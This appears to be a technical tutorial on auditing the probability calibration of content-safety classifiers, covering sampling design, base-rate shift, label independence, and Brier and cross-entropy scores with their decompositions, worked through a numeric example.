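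User reports cause a further problem because whether someone reports an item depends partly on whether it is violating. In the worked sample, 20 of the 200 items scored 0.10 are violating. If users report half of the violating items and 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers will see 10 violating and 9 harmless items. The measured risk at a score of 0.10 would then be 53% instead of 10%. Weighting by score cannot correct this, because violating and harmless items with the same score have different, unknown probabilities of being selected.

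Reports and appeals are still useful. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals against removals give a poor estimate of how many mistakes a platform makes but a good lower bound. If a platform reverses 300 removals on appeal, it has made at least 300 mistakes by its own standards, even if the people who appealed are unusual. The bound doesn't count mistakes among removals that nobody contested.

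Even a carefully drawn sample can mislead if the list it comes from is incomplete. Platforms often remove the highest-scoring items automatically, and an auditor who samples only what is left will misjudge how often high-scoring items violate the rules. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* reports that the violation rate at Facebook often fell at the top of the score range because the platform had already removed many of the clearest violations. An audit of the classifier therefore has to include removed items, along with any that the classifier failed to score.

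### From a balanced benchmark to live traffic

Another common shortcut is to check the classifier on a benchmark with equal numbers of violating and harmless items. This gives reviewers plenty of violations to study, but probabilities that are correct on the benchmark will usually be far too high in live traffic.

Odds make the calculation easy. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9. If π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem says that the odds that an item with score s is violating are

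P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often violating and harmless items get this score. The second is the odds of a violation before anyone looks at the score. On a balanced benchmark, the second factor is 1, so if 90% of the items scored 0.90 are violating, the likelihood ratio is 9.

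Now suppose that only 1% of live traffic violates policy. The second factor becomes 1/99, the odds become 9/99 = 1/11, and the probability is 1/12, or 8.3%. The score of 0.9, which was correct on the benchmark, is about 11 times too high for live traffic. At this base rate, an item would need a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of violating policy.

Auditors can get the same result by reweighting the benchmark. They give each violating item a weight of 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and each harmless one 0.99/0.50 = 1.98. Of 100 benchmark items scored 0.90, the 90 violating ones then count as 1.8 and the 10 harmless ones as 19.8, so the violating share is 1.8/21.6, again 8.3%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this reweighting for medical classifiers. For classifiers with several categories, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021)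 multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The base rate of the training data matters for the same reason. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier learns probabilities that suit the mix of classes it was trained on, unless its developers weighted the classes differently during training. A guard model trained on half violating and half harmless prompts may therefore pass a test on a balanced benchmark but overstate the risk of nearly every prompt it scores in use.

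The formula assumes that violating items have the same distribution of scores in live traffic as in the benchmark, and that harmless items do too. This is often doubtful. Suppose that 45% of the benchmark's violating prompts and 5% of its harmless ones get a score of 0.90, which gives the likelihood ratio of 9. If the benchmark's designers chose harmless prompts that look dangerous, perhaps only 0.5% of ordinary harmless prompts would get that score. The likelihood ratio in live traffic would then be 90, and the probability would be 48% instead of 8.3%. Subtler violations in live traffic would lower both numbers. The formula can show that a benchmark result will not carry over unchanged, but the auditor needs labels from live traffic to find out how likely an item with a given score is to be violating there.

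### Which property stays the same

*Calibrate-Extrapolate*, by Wu and Resnick, compares two assumptions that let an analyst estimate the base rate of violations when traffic changes after an audit, using the new traffic's scores and the old labels. The first is a stable calibration curve, which means that items with a given score are violating as often as before. The second is stable class densities, which means that the distribution of scores within each class, violating or harmless, is the same as before. The odds formula also relies on this second assumption.

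Assuming a stable curve can give a very different base rate from assuming stable class densities. In the worked sample, 10% of items score above 0.50. Suppose that this share rises to 15% and that the analyst uses only whether each item scores above or below 0.50. If the curve is stable, 52% of the items above 0.50 and 6.4% of those below it are still violating, so the base rate rises from 11% to about 13%. If the class densities are stable, 47% of violating items and 5.4% of harmless ones still score above 0.50, so the base rate must be about 23% for 15% of all items to score that high.

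Wu and Resnick ran simulations in which they knew which assumption was true. In one, the class densities stayed fixed while the base rate rose from 20% to 60%. With a classifier that separated the classes poorly, assuming a stable curve gave an estimate of 24%. In another, the curve stayed fixed and the true rate was 33%, but assuming stable densities gave an estimate of 98%. The wrong assumption caused much smaller errors when the classifier was good, with estimates of 53% and 63% when the true rate was 60% in both cases.

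Their estimates for real comments also depended on the assumption. In late 2022, Twitter/X had more toxic comments than Reddit under a stable curve and fewer under stable densities. In May 2022, the Perspective service began to give many comments much lower scores, which helped them choose between the assumptions. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate curve for the new version using the same labelled comments, and the estimates based on a stable curve hardly changed. The estimates based on stable densities dropped sharply. A sudden and lasting fall in toxicity that week is unlikely, so the stable curve seems the better assumption for those data.

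That doesn't make the assumption safe for other classifiers. If a known type of attack becomes more common, assuming stable class densities may be more accurate, and if users find a new type of attack, both assumptions can fail. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the later traffic to see which assumption held, which is worth doing for any audit that a team wants to rely on for long.

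### From Facebook's estimates to Pinterest's daily sample

Social networks developed much of this methodology to estimate how common violations are. The Facebook system described in 2020 had roughly 1,000 new labels a day for each of hundreds of policies. For some policies, only 1 item in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 violated the policy, so there were no labelled violations on many days. Torabi, Arora and colleagues pooled 30 days of labels, divided the scores into 5 to 10 buckets and weighted each bucket's violation rate by its share of all items. To keep buckets without violations from getting a rate of zero, they added a fraction of an imaginary violating item and an equal fraction of an imaginary harmless one. They reported a cautious upper bound instead of a best estimate.

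Poms and colleagues worked on categories that make up at most 0.1% of images. Their method labels a small batch, uses it to recalibrate the classifier's scores, and then uses the recalibrated scores to choose the next batch. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. But they sampled only the higher-scoring images, widening the range with each batch, and accepted a slight bias to reduce noise. This would be a bad choice for a safety audit, because the harms the classifier missed would be among the excluded items. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used strata to estimate what share of violations a filter catches. It addresses the EU law that requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation.

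Pinterest now runs a system of this kind every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content. An item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that keeps every item in the running. Items without a score get a stand-in value such as the day's median, so new content is not left out. The estimate then divides by the selection probabilities, and Pinterest publishes it internally with a 95% confidence interval.

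Sampling with the risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Giving the scores too much influence widened the interval. With the score raised to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Making the risk scores less accurate also widened the interval, by up to 63%, but introduced almost no bias. This is a strong argument for the design, since the classifier being audited can help choose the sample even if its probabilities are wrong.

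A language model labels the items, which lets Pinterest collect tens of thousands of labels a day for a single policy. Before launch, the company checks the model against a gold set labelled by policy experts and against the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends people a random part of the daily sample, drawn with the same probabilities. An audit against human labels could use that part directly, but it would have to allow for the model's mistakes if it used the model's labels. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on reports alone.

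### Keeping the labels independent

Even a well-drawn sample is of little use if reviewers can see the classifier's scores. Suppose that in the worked sample, seeing a score of 0.60 persuaded reviewers to flag 12 of the 36 items they would otherwise have passed. The number flagged would rise from 24 to 36 of the 60 items, and the classifier would look perfectly calibrated at that score.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this kind of influence in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them. When the researchers evaluated the model against the resulting labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some categories. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster.

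Seeing the model's answer can also help people notice things they had overlooked. Mohl and colleagues let graders see the scanners' output in their final test, and some of the flaws would have been difficult or impossible to find without it. But the graders' agreement with the scanners is then no longer independent evidence. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes in text, annotators see the model's output only after making their first judgment, which is a good compromise. An auditor can use the first label to measure calibration and keep any later correction in a separate column. Reviewers should also get items from all strata in random order, because they could infer the scores from a queue of only high-scoring items.

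The audit items also have to stay out of the classifier's training data, or the audit will partly measure how well the classifier memorized them. They have to be separate from the data used for recalibration as well. In the worked sample, 28 of the 40 items scored 0.90 are violating, so a team might replace 0.90 with 0.70. If it checked the new score on the same 40 items, the measured error would be zero because 0.70 was calculated from those items, even if the true rate in traffic were 80%.

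Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on one set of records, then froze the scanners and tested them on another set. Two of their benchmarks supplied records for both sets, but from different tasks. A safety team can do something similar by randomly assigning the items in each stratum to recalibration or audit before anyone labels them. Near-copies, such as prompts made from one jailbreak template, should go in the same group. After an audit, the team can use its items as training data if the next audit draws new ones.

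## Scoring the probabilities with cross-entropy and the Brier score

A reliability diagram shows where a classifier's probabilities are wrong, but a team comparing two classifiers usually wants one number for each. Expected calibration error is a poor choice, because a classifier can bring it to zero by always stating the base rate. For this reason *RCProb* (2026), a paper on rule-based classifiers, reports cross-entropy and the Brier score alongside calibration error. Both improve when the scores are better calibrated, and also when they better separate violating items from harmless ones.

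Each measure gives every reviewed item a loss and averages the losses. For an item with risk probability s and label y,

Brier loss = (s − y)²

cross-entropy loss = −ln s if y = 1, and −ln(1 − s) if y = 0

A violating item scored 0.90 has a Brier loss of 0.01 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.11. A harmless item with the same score has losses of 0.81 and 2.30.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared loss for forecasts of rain. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic loss in 1952. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those here. Some papers, including *RCProb*, still do this, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses to interpret a Brier score of 0.16.

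### Why the true probability scores best

Brier wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

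Suppose that an item has a true probability q of being labelled violating. With one reviewer, the earlier noise-floor formula gives its expected Brier loss as

(s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The classifier can only affect (s − q)², which is zero at s = q and positive everywhere else.

The expected cross-entropy loss is −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s is

(s − q) / (s(1 − s))

which is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it. The loss therefore falls until s reaches q and rises afterwards.

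Absolute error, |s − y|, can favor a score of 0 over the true probability. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)s, a straight line in s that is lowest at s = 0 whenever q is below 0.50. For an item with a 20% risk, a score of 0.20 has an expected error of 0.32, while a score of 0 has an expected error of 0.20. In the worked sample, the classifier's mean absolute error is 0.148, and a program that gave every item a 0 would get 0.110, so an auditor who used absolute error would choose that program over the classifier.

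Accuracy has a milder defect. Reporting the true probability gives the best expected accuracy, but so does reporting any other score on the same side of 0.50. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, therefore class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. If the classifier in the worked sample gave 0.99 to the 60 items it scored at 0.60, its accuracy would still be 89.4%, but its Brier score would rise from 0.079 to 0.098 and its cross-entropy from 0.28 to 0.40.

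Accuracy is nevertheless the usual choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used cross-entropy.

### Scores for the worked sample

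Here is what each group of items contributes to the two averages.

| Risk probability | Violating | Harmless | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 | 582 | 0.0175 | 0.0822 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 180 | 0.0180 | 0.0650 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 80 | 0.0170 | 0.0526 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 36 | 0.0168 | 0.0452 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 12 | 0.0100 | 0.0306 |
| All | 110 | 890 | 0.0793 | 0.2756 |

The 18 violating items scored 0.02 account for about a quarter of the cross-entropy on their own.

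If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities that the classifier gave to the labels that occurred, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of this product, divided by the number of items. A cross-entropy of 0.2756 therefore means that the classifier gave the correct labels a geometric mean probability of exp(−0.2756) = 0.76.

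Neither number means much without a reference. The usual one is a program that gives every item the base rate π, which is the best that a program can do if it cannot tell items apart. Its Brier score is π(1 − π), and its cross-entropy is −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π). With a base rate of 11%, these are 0.0979 and 0.3465. The skill score is the share of this reference loss that the classifier removes:

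skill = 1 − (classifier's loss / reference loss)

The classifier's skill is 19% by the Brier score and 20% by cross-entropy. A skill of 0 means doing no better than always predicting the base rate, and a program that gave every item a probability of 0 would have a Brier skill of −12%. In Brier's own example, ten forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for always predicting the observed 30% rate of rain, which is a skill of 55%. Brier's original formula sums over both outcomes, which doubles the scores, but this factor of two cancels out when calculating skill.

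Raw scores from data with different base rates are not comparable, because the reference score, which comes from predicting the base rate for every example, changes so much. The reference Brier score is 0.25 on a balanced benchmark but 0.0099 in traffic with 1% violations. A classifier that scores 0.15 on the benchmark has a skill of 40%, meaning its score is 40% lower than the reference, while one that scores 0.02 in the traffic does worse than the reference, with about twice its score.

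Skill scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the earlier sampling example, reviewing 200 items at each score doubles the classifier's unweighted Brier score to 0.164. Because the base rate in that sample is 28.6%, the Brier skill is almost unchanged at 20%, but the cross-entropy skill falls from 20% to 16%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of cases, since some sets are harder to predict. A skill of 100% is also usually impossible to achieve. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a logarithmic skill score and notes that the best achievable value is unknown, and is below 1 unless the available information fully determines the outcome.

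The skill score is no longer exactly proper if the auditor takes the reference base rate from the audit sample, because the labels then affect both parts of the fraction. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that using a base rate from other data avoids this problem. The effect shrinks as the sample grows and hardly matters with 1,000 items.

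### Confident mistakes

The two rules differ most when a classifier is nearly certain and wrong. For a violating item, the losses are:

| Risk probability | Brier loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Once a violating item's score is below 0.01, lowering it further hardly changes the Brier loss, but each tenfold drop adds 2.30 to the item's cross-entropy loss. One violating item scored 0.0001 adds about 0.0092 to the cross-entropy of 1,000 items and at most 0.001 to their Brier score. Sampling weights can increase these effects. In the earlier sampling example, each reviewed item from the lowest stratum represented 300 of the 100,000 items in the traffic, so one violating item scored 0.0001 in that stratum would add 0.028 to the cross-entropy,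 a tenth of the total.

The choice between the two scores matters for rare, severe harms. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares them for an event with a true probability of 0.001, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. A forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, because the expected score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. The same forecast of 0 has an infinite expected cross-entropy, the worst possible score.

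*The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding from similar examples that nobody should use the Brier score to compare or calibrate forecasts, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. The true probability still has the best expected Brier score, and the examples only show how the rule ranks two wrong forecasts. That ranking does matter, since real classifiers are always somewhat wrong, and for a harm such as help with nerve agents few operators would want a forecast of 0 to score better than one of 0.003.

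Cross-entropy can help only if the sample contains a violation. Without one, a classifier that always outputs a probability of 0 gets a perfect score on both cross-entropy and the Brier score.

Cross-entropy also penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently when the errors are smaller. If the true risk is 0.10, scores of 0.05 and 0.15 have the same expected Brier loss. By cross-entropy, the excess over the best possible expected loss is 0.021 for 0.05 and 0.011 for 0.15. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves in general that, of two forecasts that miss by the same amount, the one nearer to 0.50 gets the better expected logarithmic score. This favours overstating the risk of low-risk items, which is often the safer mistake, but understating it for items with a true risk of 0.90.

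A single wrong label can raise the cross-entropy as much as a real miss. If a reviewer mistakenly marks a harmless item scored 0.0001 as violating, the cross-entropy again rises by 0.0092. Ten such errors in 1,000 items would add 0.092 to the cross-entropy, a third of the worked sample's total, but only 0.010 to the Brier score. Having an expert review the items with the largest losses is sensible, but if the expert corrects only those, the audit will favour the classifier, because wrong labels that agree with it stay in the data.

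### Zeros, ones and clipping

A classifier's average cross-entropy is infinite if it gives even one violating item a score of exactly 0. This often happens by accident. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.00 for any score below 0.005. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid function also rounds to exactly 1 once its input x is above about 17, which makes the loss infinite if the item is harmless. An auditor with access to x can instead calculate a harmless item's loss as ln(1 + exp(x)), which is about 17 when x is 17.

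When x is unavailable, the usual remedy is clipping, which raises every score below a small number ε to ε and lowers every score above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The choice of ε then determines the penalty for a clipped mistake. One violating item scored 0 adds 0.007 to the mean cross-entropy of 1,000 items if ε is 0.001, but 0.035 if ε is 10⁻¹⁵. An audit that reports cross-entropy should therefore state ε and how many items were clipped, but this isn't necessary for the Brier score, which needs no clipping.

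Capping the loss is worse than clipping the scores. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) finds that a bounded logarithmic loss can rank a wrong forecast above the true one. Suppose the true risk is 0.002 and the auditor caps each item's loss at 6.91. A classifier that outputs 0 then has an expected loss of 0.0138, lower than the 0.0144 for one that outputs 0.002. If the auditor instead clips the scores at ε = 0.001, the classifier that outputs 0 also incurs a small loss on every harmless item. Its expected loss rises to 0.0148, which is higher than the 0.0144 for the true risk. Clipping still makes all scores below ε equivalent.

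### Choosing between them

The case for cross-entropy is strongest when small probabilities matter, because it treats 0.0001 and 0.01 as very different. Developers also usually train classifiers to minimise it, so training and audit use the same measure. Cross-entropy, or the logarithmic score, is also commonly defended as the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred, but *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* notes that this argument needs more than two possible outcomes. It does not apply to a yes-or-no label, where the probability of one outcome fixes the other.

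The Brier score suits audits with coarse or rounded scores, or with labels that may be badly wrong. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* mentions that a quadratic loss was adequate for predicting the winners of sports games, where most probabilities were near 0.50, but favours the logarithm when probabilities range from above 0.10 to around 0.01. Safety scores usually cover at least that range.

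Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work, and a disagreement between them is informative. Suppose a second classifier matches the one in the worked sample, except that it gives a correct 0.40 to the 60 items the first scored 0.60, and 0.0001 to two of the 18 violating items the first scored 0.02. Its Brier score is better (0.0770 against 0.0793), but its cross-entropy is worse (0.2814 against 0.2756). A team that saw only the Brier score would switch classifiers without noticing that the new one rates two violating items as almost certainly safe. Each score also combines calibration and discrimination in one number. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that an auditor can split this number into parts for any proper loss.

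### Scores as averages over thresholds

We can also interpret these scores in terms of the blocking threshold c = F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a wrong block and M is the loss from a miss. If we scale the two losses so that they add up to 1, then F equals c and M equals 1 − c.

A violating item with score s gets through at every threshold above s, at a cost of 1 − c each time. A harmless item gets blocked at every threshold below s, at a cost of c. Now add up these costs over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight w(c):

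loss for a violating item = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from s to 1

loss for a harmless item = ∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to s

With w(c) = 2, the integrals are (1 − s)² and s², which give the Brier loss. With w(c) = 1 / (c(1 − c)), they are −ln s and −ln(1 − s), which give the cross-entropy loss. Flores and Schiff leave out the 2, which doesn't affect rankings. Buja and colleagues trace the idea to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and its most general form to Schervish in 1989. Schervish showed that essentially every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is an average of this kind, so choosing a rule means choosing how much weight each threshold gets.

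The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while cross-entropy gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Cross-entropy gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 slightly more weight than the range from 0.10 to 0.50, whereas the Brier score gives the lower range about 44 times less weight than the higher one. In the worked sample, thresholds below 0.10 account for 8% of the Brier score and 27% of the cross-entropy.

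A platform may need a different weighting from either of these. One that removes posts automatically only above 0.95 treats a wrong removal as 19 times as bad as a miss, while one that alerts staff to any prompt above 0.01 treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The classifier in the worked sample has a skill of about 20%, but it is no use to either platform because its scores range from 0.02 to 0.90. The first platform would never remove anything, and the second would send every prompt to its staff.

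Medical statisticians Assel and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017, arguing that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and their co-authors respond by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. For the Brier score, this only requires clipping all scores to that range, calculating the Brier score as usual and subtracting π(1 − b)² + (1 − π)a², which is the same for every classifier tested on the same labels. Clipping scores to between ε and 1 − ε before calculating cross-entropy likewise ignores thresholds outside that range.

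Skill within a range of thresholds can differ greatly from the overall score. In the worked sample, the classifier's skill is 44% for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, but −7% for thresholds between 0.50 and 0.90. Operators with thresholds in the higher range would do slightly better on average if they ignored the classifier and blocked nothing.

Buja and colleagues offer a smoother option, with weights proportional to c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting them to 0 gives cross-entropy. When both are positive, the weights centre on α / (α + β), so α = 19 and β = 1 would suit the platform that acts at 0.95. Larger values in the same ratio concentrate the weight more. In the limit only one threshold counts, and the rule, like accuracy, ignores any change in a score that does not cross it. Spreading the weight over a moderately wide range of thresholds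 is safer, since operators seldom know exactly how serious each kind of mistake is and may change the threshold later.

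## Splitting the loss into miscalibration and uncertainty

A classifier can have a poor Brier score because its probabilities are wrong or because it cannot tell violating items from harmless ones, and the score alone does not show which. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a Brier score of 0.15, which could come from a classifier with perfect probabilities on an unpredictable task or from a poor classifier on a task with clear answers. A safety team needs to know the cause because correcting the probabilities may take only a table that changes every 0.60 to 0.40, whereas separating items that the classifier confuses usually takes a new classifier.

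### Miscalibration plus remaining uncertainty

Take all the items with score s, and let r be the share of them that are violating. If ℓ(s, 1) is the loss on a violating item and ℓ(s, 0) the loss on a harmless one, the average loss on these items is

L(s, r) = r ℓ(s, 1) + (1 − r) ℓ(s, 0)

If the classifier had given them a score of r instead, their average loss would have been L(r, r). Adding and subtracting this amount gives

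L(s, r) = [L(s, r) − L(r, r)] + L(r, r)

The part in brackets is the divergence, the extra loss from stating s when the rate is r. With a proper scoring rule it is never negative, because no s has a lower expected loss than r itself. L(r, r) is the entropy, the expected loss that remains when s equals r. Averaged over all items, the divergence is the miscalibration term and the entropy is the remaining uncertainty.

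| Rule | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (s − r)² | r(1 − r) |
| Cross-entropy | r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) | −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) |

For cross-entropy, the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the entropy is the Shannon entropy. Both entropies are zero when r is 0 or 1 and highest when r is 0.50.

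In the worked sample, 40% of the 60 items scored 0.60 are violating. Their Brier divergence is 0.20² = 0.04 and their entropy is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so their average loss is 0.28. They make up 6% of the sample and therefore add 0.0024 to the miscalibration term and 0.0144 to the remaining uncertainty. The same calculation for every score gives:

| Risk probability | Observed rate | Brier: miscalibration | Brier: remaining uncertainty | Cross-entropy: miscalibration | Cross-entropy: remaining uncertainty |
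|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.0175 | 0.0013 | 0.0808 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0 | 0.0180 | 0 | 0.0650 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.0010 | 0.0160 | 0.0026 | 0.0500 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.0024 | 0.0144 | 0.0049 | 0.0404 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.0016 | 0.0084 | 0.0061 | 0.0244 |
| All | 11% | 0.0051 | 0.0743 | 0.0149 | 0.2607 |

Miscalibration accounts for only 6% of the Brier score and 5% of the cross-entropy. Perfectly remapping the probabilities would lower the Brier score only from 0.0793 to 0.0743. The classifier overstates the risk of its highest-scored items by 20 percentage points, but the gain is small because only a tenth of the items have errors that large.

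Which items contribute most to the miscalibration depends on the rule. The 60 items scored 0.60 and the 40 items scored 0.90 have the same gap of 20 points. By the Brier score, the items scored 0.60 contribute the most (47%, against 32% for those scored 0.90) because there are more of them. By cross-entropy, the items scored 0.90 contribute the most (41%, against 33% for those scored 0.60) because this rule penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1.

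This matters most for items with low scores. The 600 items scored 0.02 account for 1% of the miscalibration under the Brier score and 9% under cross-entropy. In the earlier example with another 9,000 such items, their shares would be 16% and 61%. An auditor who looked only at the Brier term could easily miss that the classifier understates the risk of nearly all traffic.

Both terms, like the total scores, need weights if the auditor sampled by score. With 200 reviews at each score and no weights, the Brier miscalibration would be 0.018 instead of 0.0051.

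### Resolution

The remaining uncertainty, like the total loss, is easiest to judge against a program that gives every item the base rate π. At any one score, the program's average loss is L(π, r), which is a straight line in r. Its average over all scores is therefore L(π, π), the entropy of the base rate. The two-part split also applies to this program at each score, with π in place of s. Averaging over the scores gives

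entropy of π = average divergence between π and r + remaining uncertainty

The average divergence on the right is the resolution. It is large if the observed rates at different scores are far from the base rate, and zero if every score has the same rate. Solving for the remaining uncertainty and putting the result into the two-part split gives the three-part form:

loss = base-rate uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

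For the worked sample, up to rounding:

Brier score: 0.0979 − 0.0236 + 0.0051 = 0.0793

Cross-entropy: 0.3465 − 0.0858 + 0.0149 = 0.2756

With the Brier score, the resolution is the variance of the observed rates around the base rate. The 40 items scored 0.90 contribute 59% of it because their 70% violation rate is so far from the 11% base rate. The 200 items scored 0.10 contribute almost none, although their score is exactly right. So the classifier's highest scores are its most useful, even though they are much too high.

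The skill score from the previous section is the resolution minus the miscalibration, divided by the base-rate uncertainty. A classifier therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. Remapping can raise the skill score to at most the resolution divided by the base-rate uncertainty. Here, that would be an increase from 19% to 24% by the Brier score and from 20% to 25% by cross-entropy.

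The base-rate term is the same for every classifier tested on the same labels. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) splits the Brier scores of language models' ratings of their own answers and leaves this term out when comparing different kinds of rating. That is sensible, but comparing classifiers tested on different items requires all three terms.

### Remapping as a way to measure the terms

Sanders worked out the two-part split of the Brier score in 1963, and Murphy the three-part split in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split to any proper score for yes-or-no outcomes in a paper usually dated 1983. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to outcomes with more than two values, and reports learning of DeGroot and Fienberg's result only while writing the paper.

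Bröcker also showed that if someone could imitate one classifier using only another's scores, perhaps with some added randomness, the imitated classifier can't have more resolution than the other, whichever proper score the auditor uses. For example, rounding a classifier's scores to one decimal can never increase their resolution.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) replaced Murphy's long, partly geometrical derivation with two subtractions. The auditor calculates the loss for the original scores, the remapped scores and the base rate. In the worked sample, these Brier scores are 0.0793, 0.0743 and 0.0979. The original loss minus the remapped loss is the miscalibration (0.0051, using unrounded losses), and the base-rate loss minus the remapped loss is the resolution (0.0236). The same subtractions work for any scoring rule, without a formula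 for its divergence.

They also let the auditor choose a reference that is harder to beat than the base rate. Siegert did this with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for numerical forecasts. Resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when a forecast based on the previous summer replaced the long-run distribution as the reference. A platform could similarly use a separate base rate for each product. If violations are far more common in image uploads than in private notes, a classifier should get little credit for scoring images higher on average.

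Grouping similar scores into bins can change the results. Suppose an auditor puts the items scored 0.60 and 0.90 into one bin, with a mean score of 0.72 and an observed rate of 52%. Applied to these bin averages, Murphy's formulas add up to 0.0815 instead of 0.0793, because they treat all 100 items as if they had been scored 0.72. Siegert's subtractions still add up to the right total, but they put the miscalibration at 0.0029 instead of 0.0051. Remapping the whole bin to 0.52 removes the useful difference between 0.60 and 0.90, so the remapped scores look worse than they should. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer items, and *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* warns that the standard formulas overestimate miscalibration in small samples.

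The alternative to bins is to fit a smooth or order-preserving correction to the probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the remaining uncertainty is the lowest loss any remapping could reach, and that the miscalibration is the original loss minus that minimum. The paper estimates both with temperature scaling.

This estimate depends on how well the correction fits the miscalibration. In the worked sample, the best temperature is about 1.12 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.2756 to 0.2735. An auditor who relied on it would put the miscalibration at 0.002, a seventh of the true figure, and count the rest as remaining uncertainty. Temperature scaling misses most of the miscalibration because a temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.50, while the score of 0.30 should fall to 0.20. Isotonic regression, which finds the best remapping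 that never reverses the order of two scores, would recover the full 0.0149 because the observed rates rise with the score.

### Calibrated scores with little information

A program that gives every item the base rate has no miscalibration and zero resolution, so its loss equals the base-rate uncertainty. For example, in *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) asked language models to judge, from a summary of an AI agent's stored memories, whether the memory covered a given question. It covered 35 of the 588 questions in a hard set, a base rate of 5.95%.

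The raw scores had an ECE of 0.1741, and rescaling them with a logistic curve cut this to 0.0029. A constant prediction of 5.95%, which can't distinguish one case from another, had an ECE of 0.0000. Comparing Brier scores shows how much information the classifier's scores added. The Brier score was 0.0519 for the rescaled scores and 0.0560 for the constant, a skill of 7%. The rescaled probabilities for the full summary never rose above 0.375, so an operator using a threshold of 0.50 would have flagged nothing.

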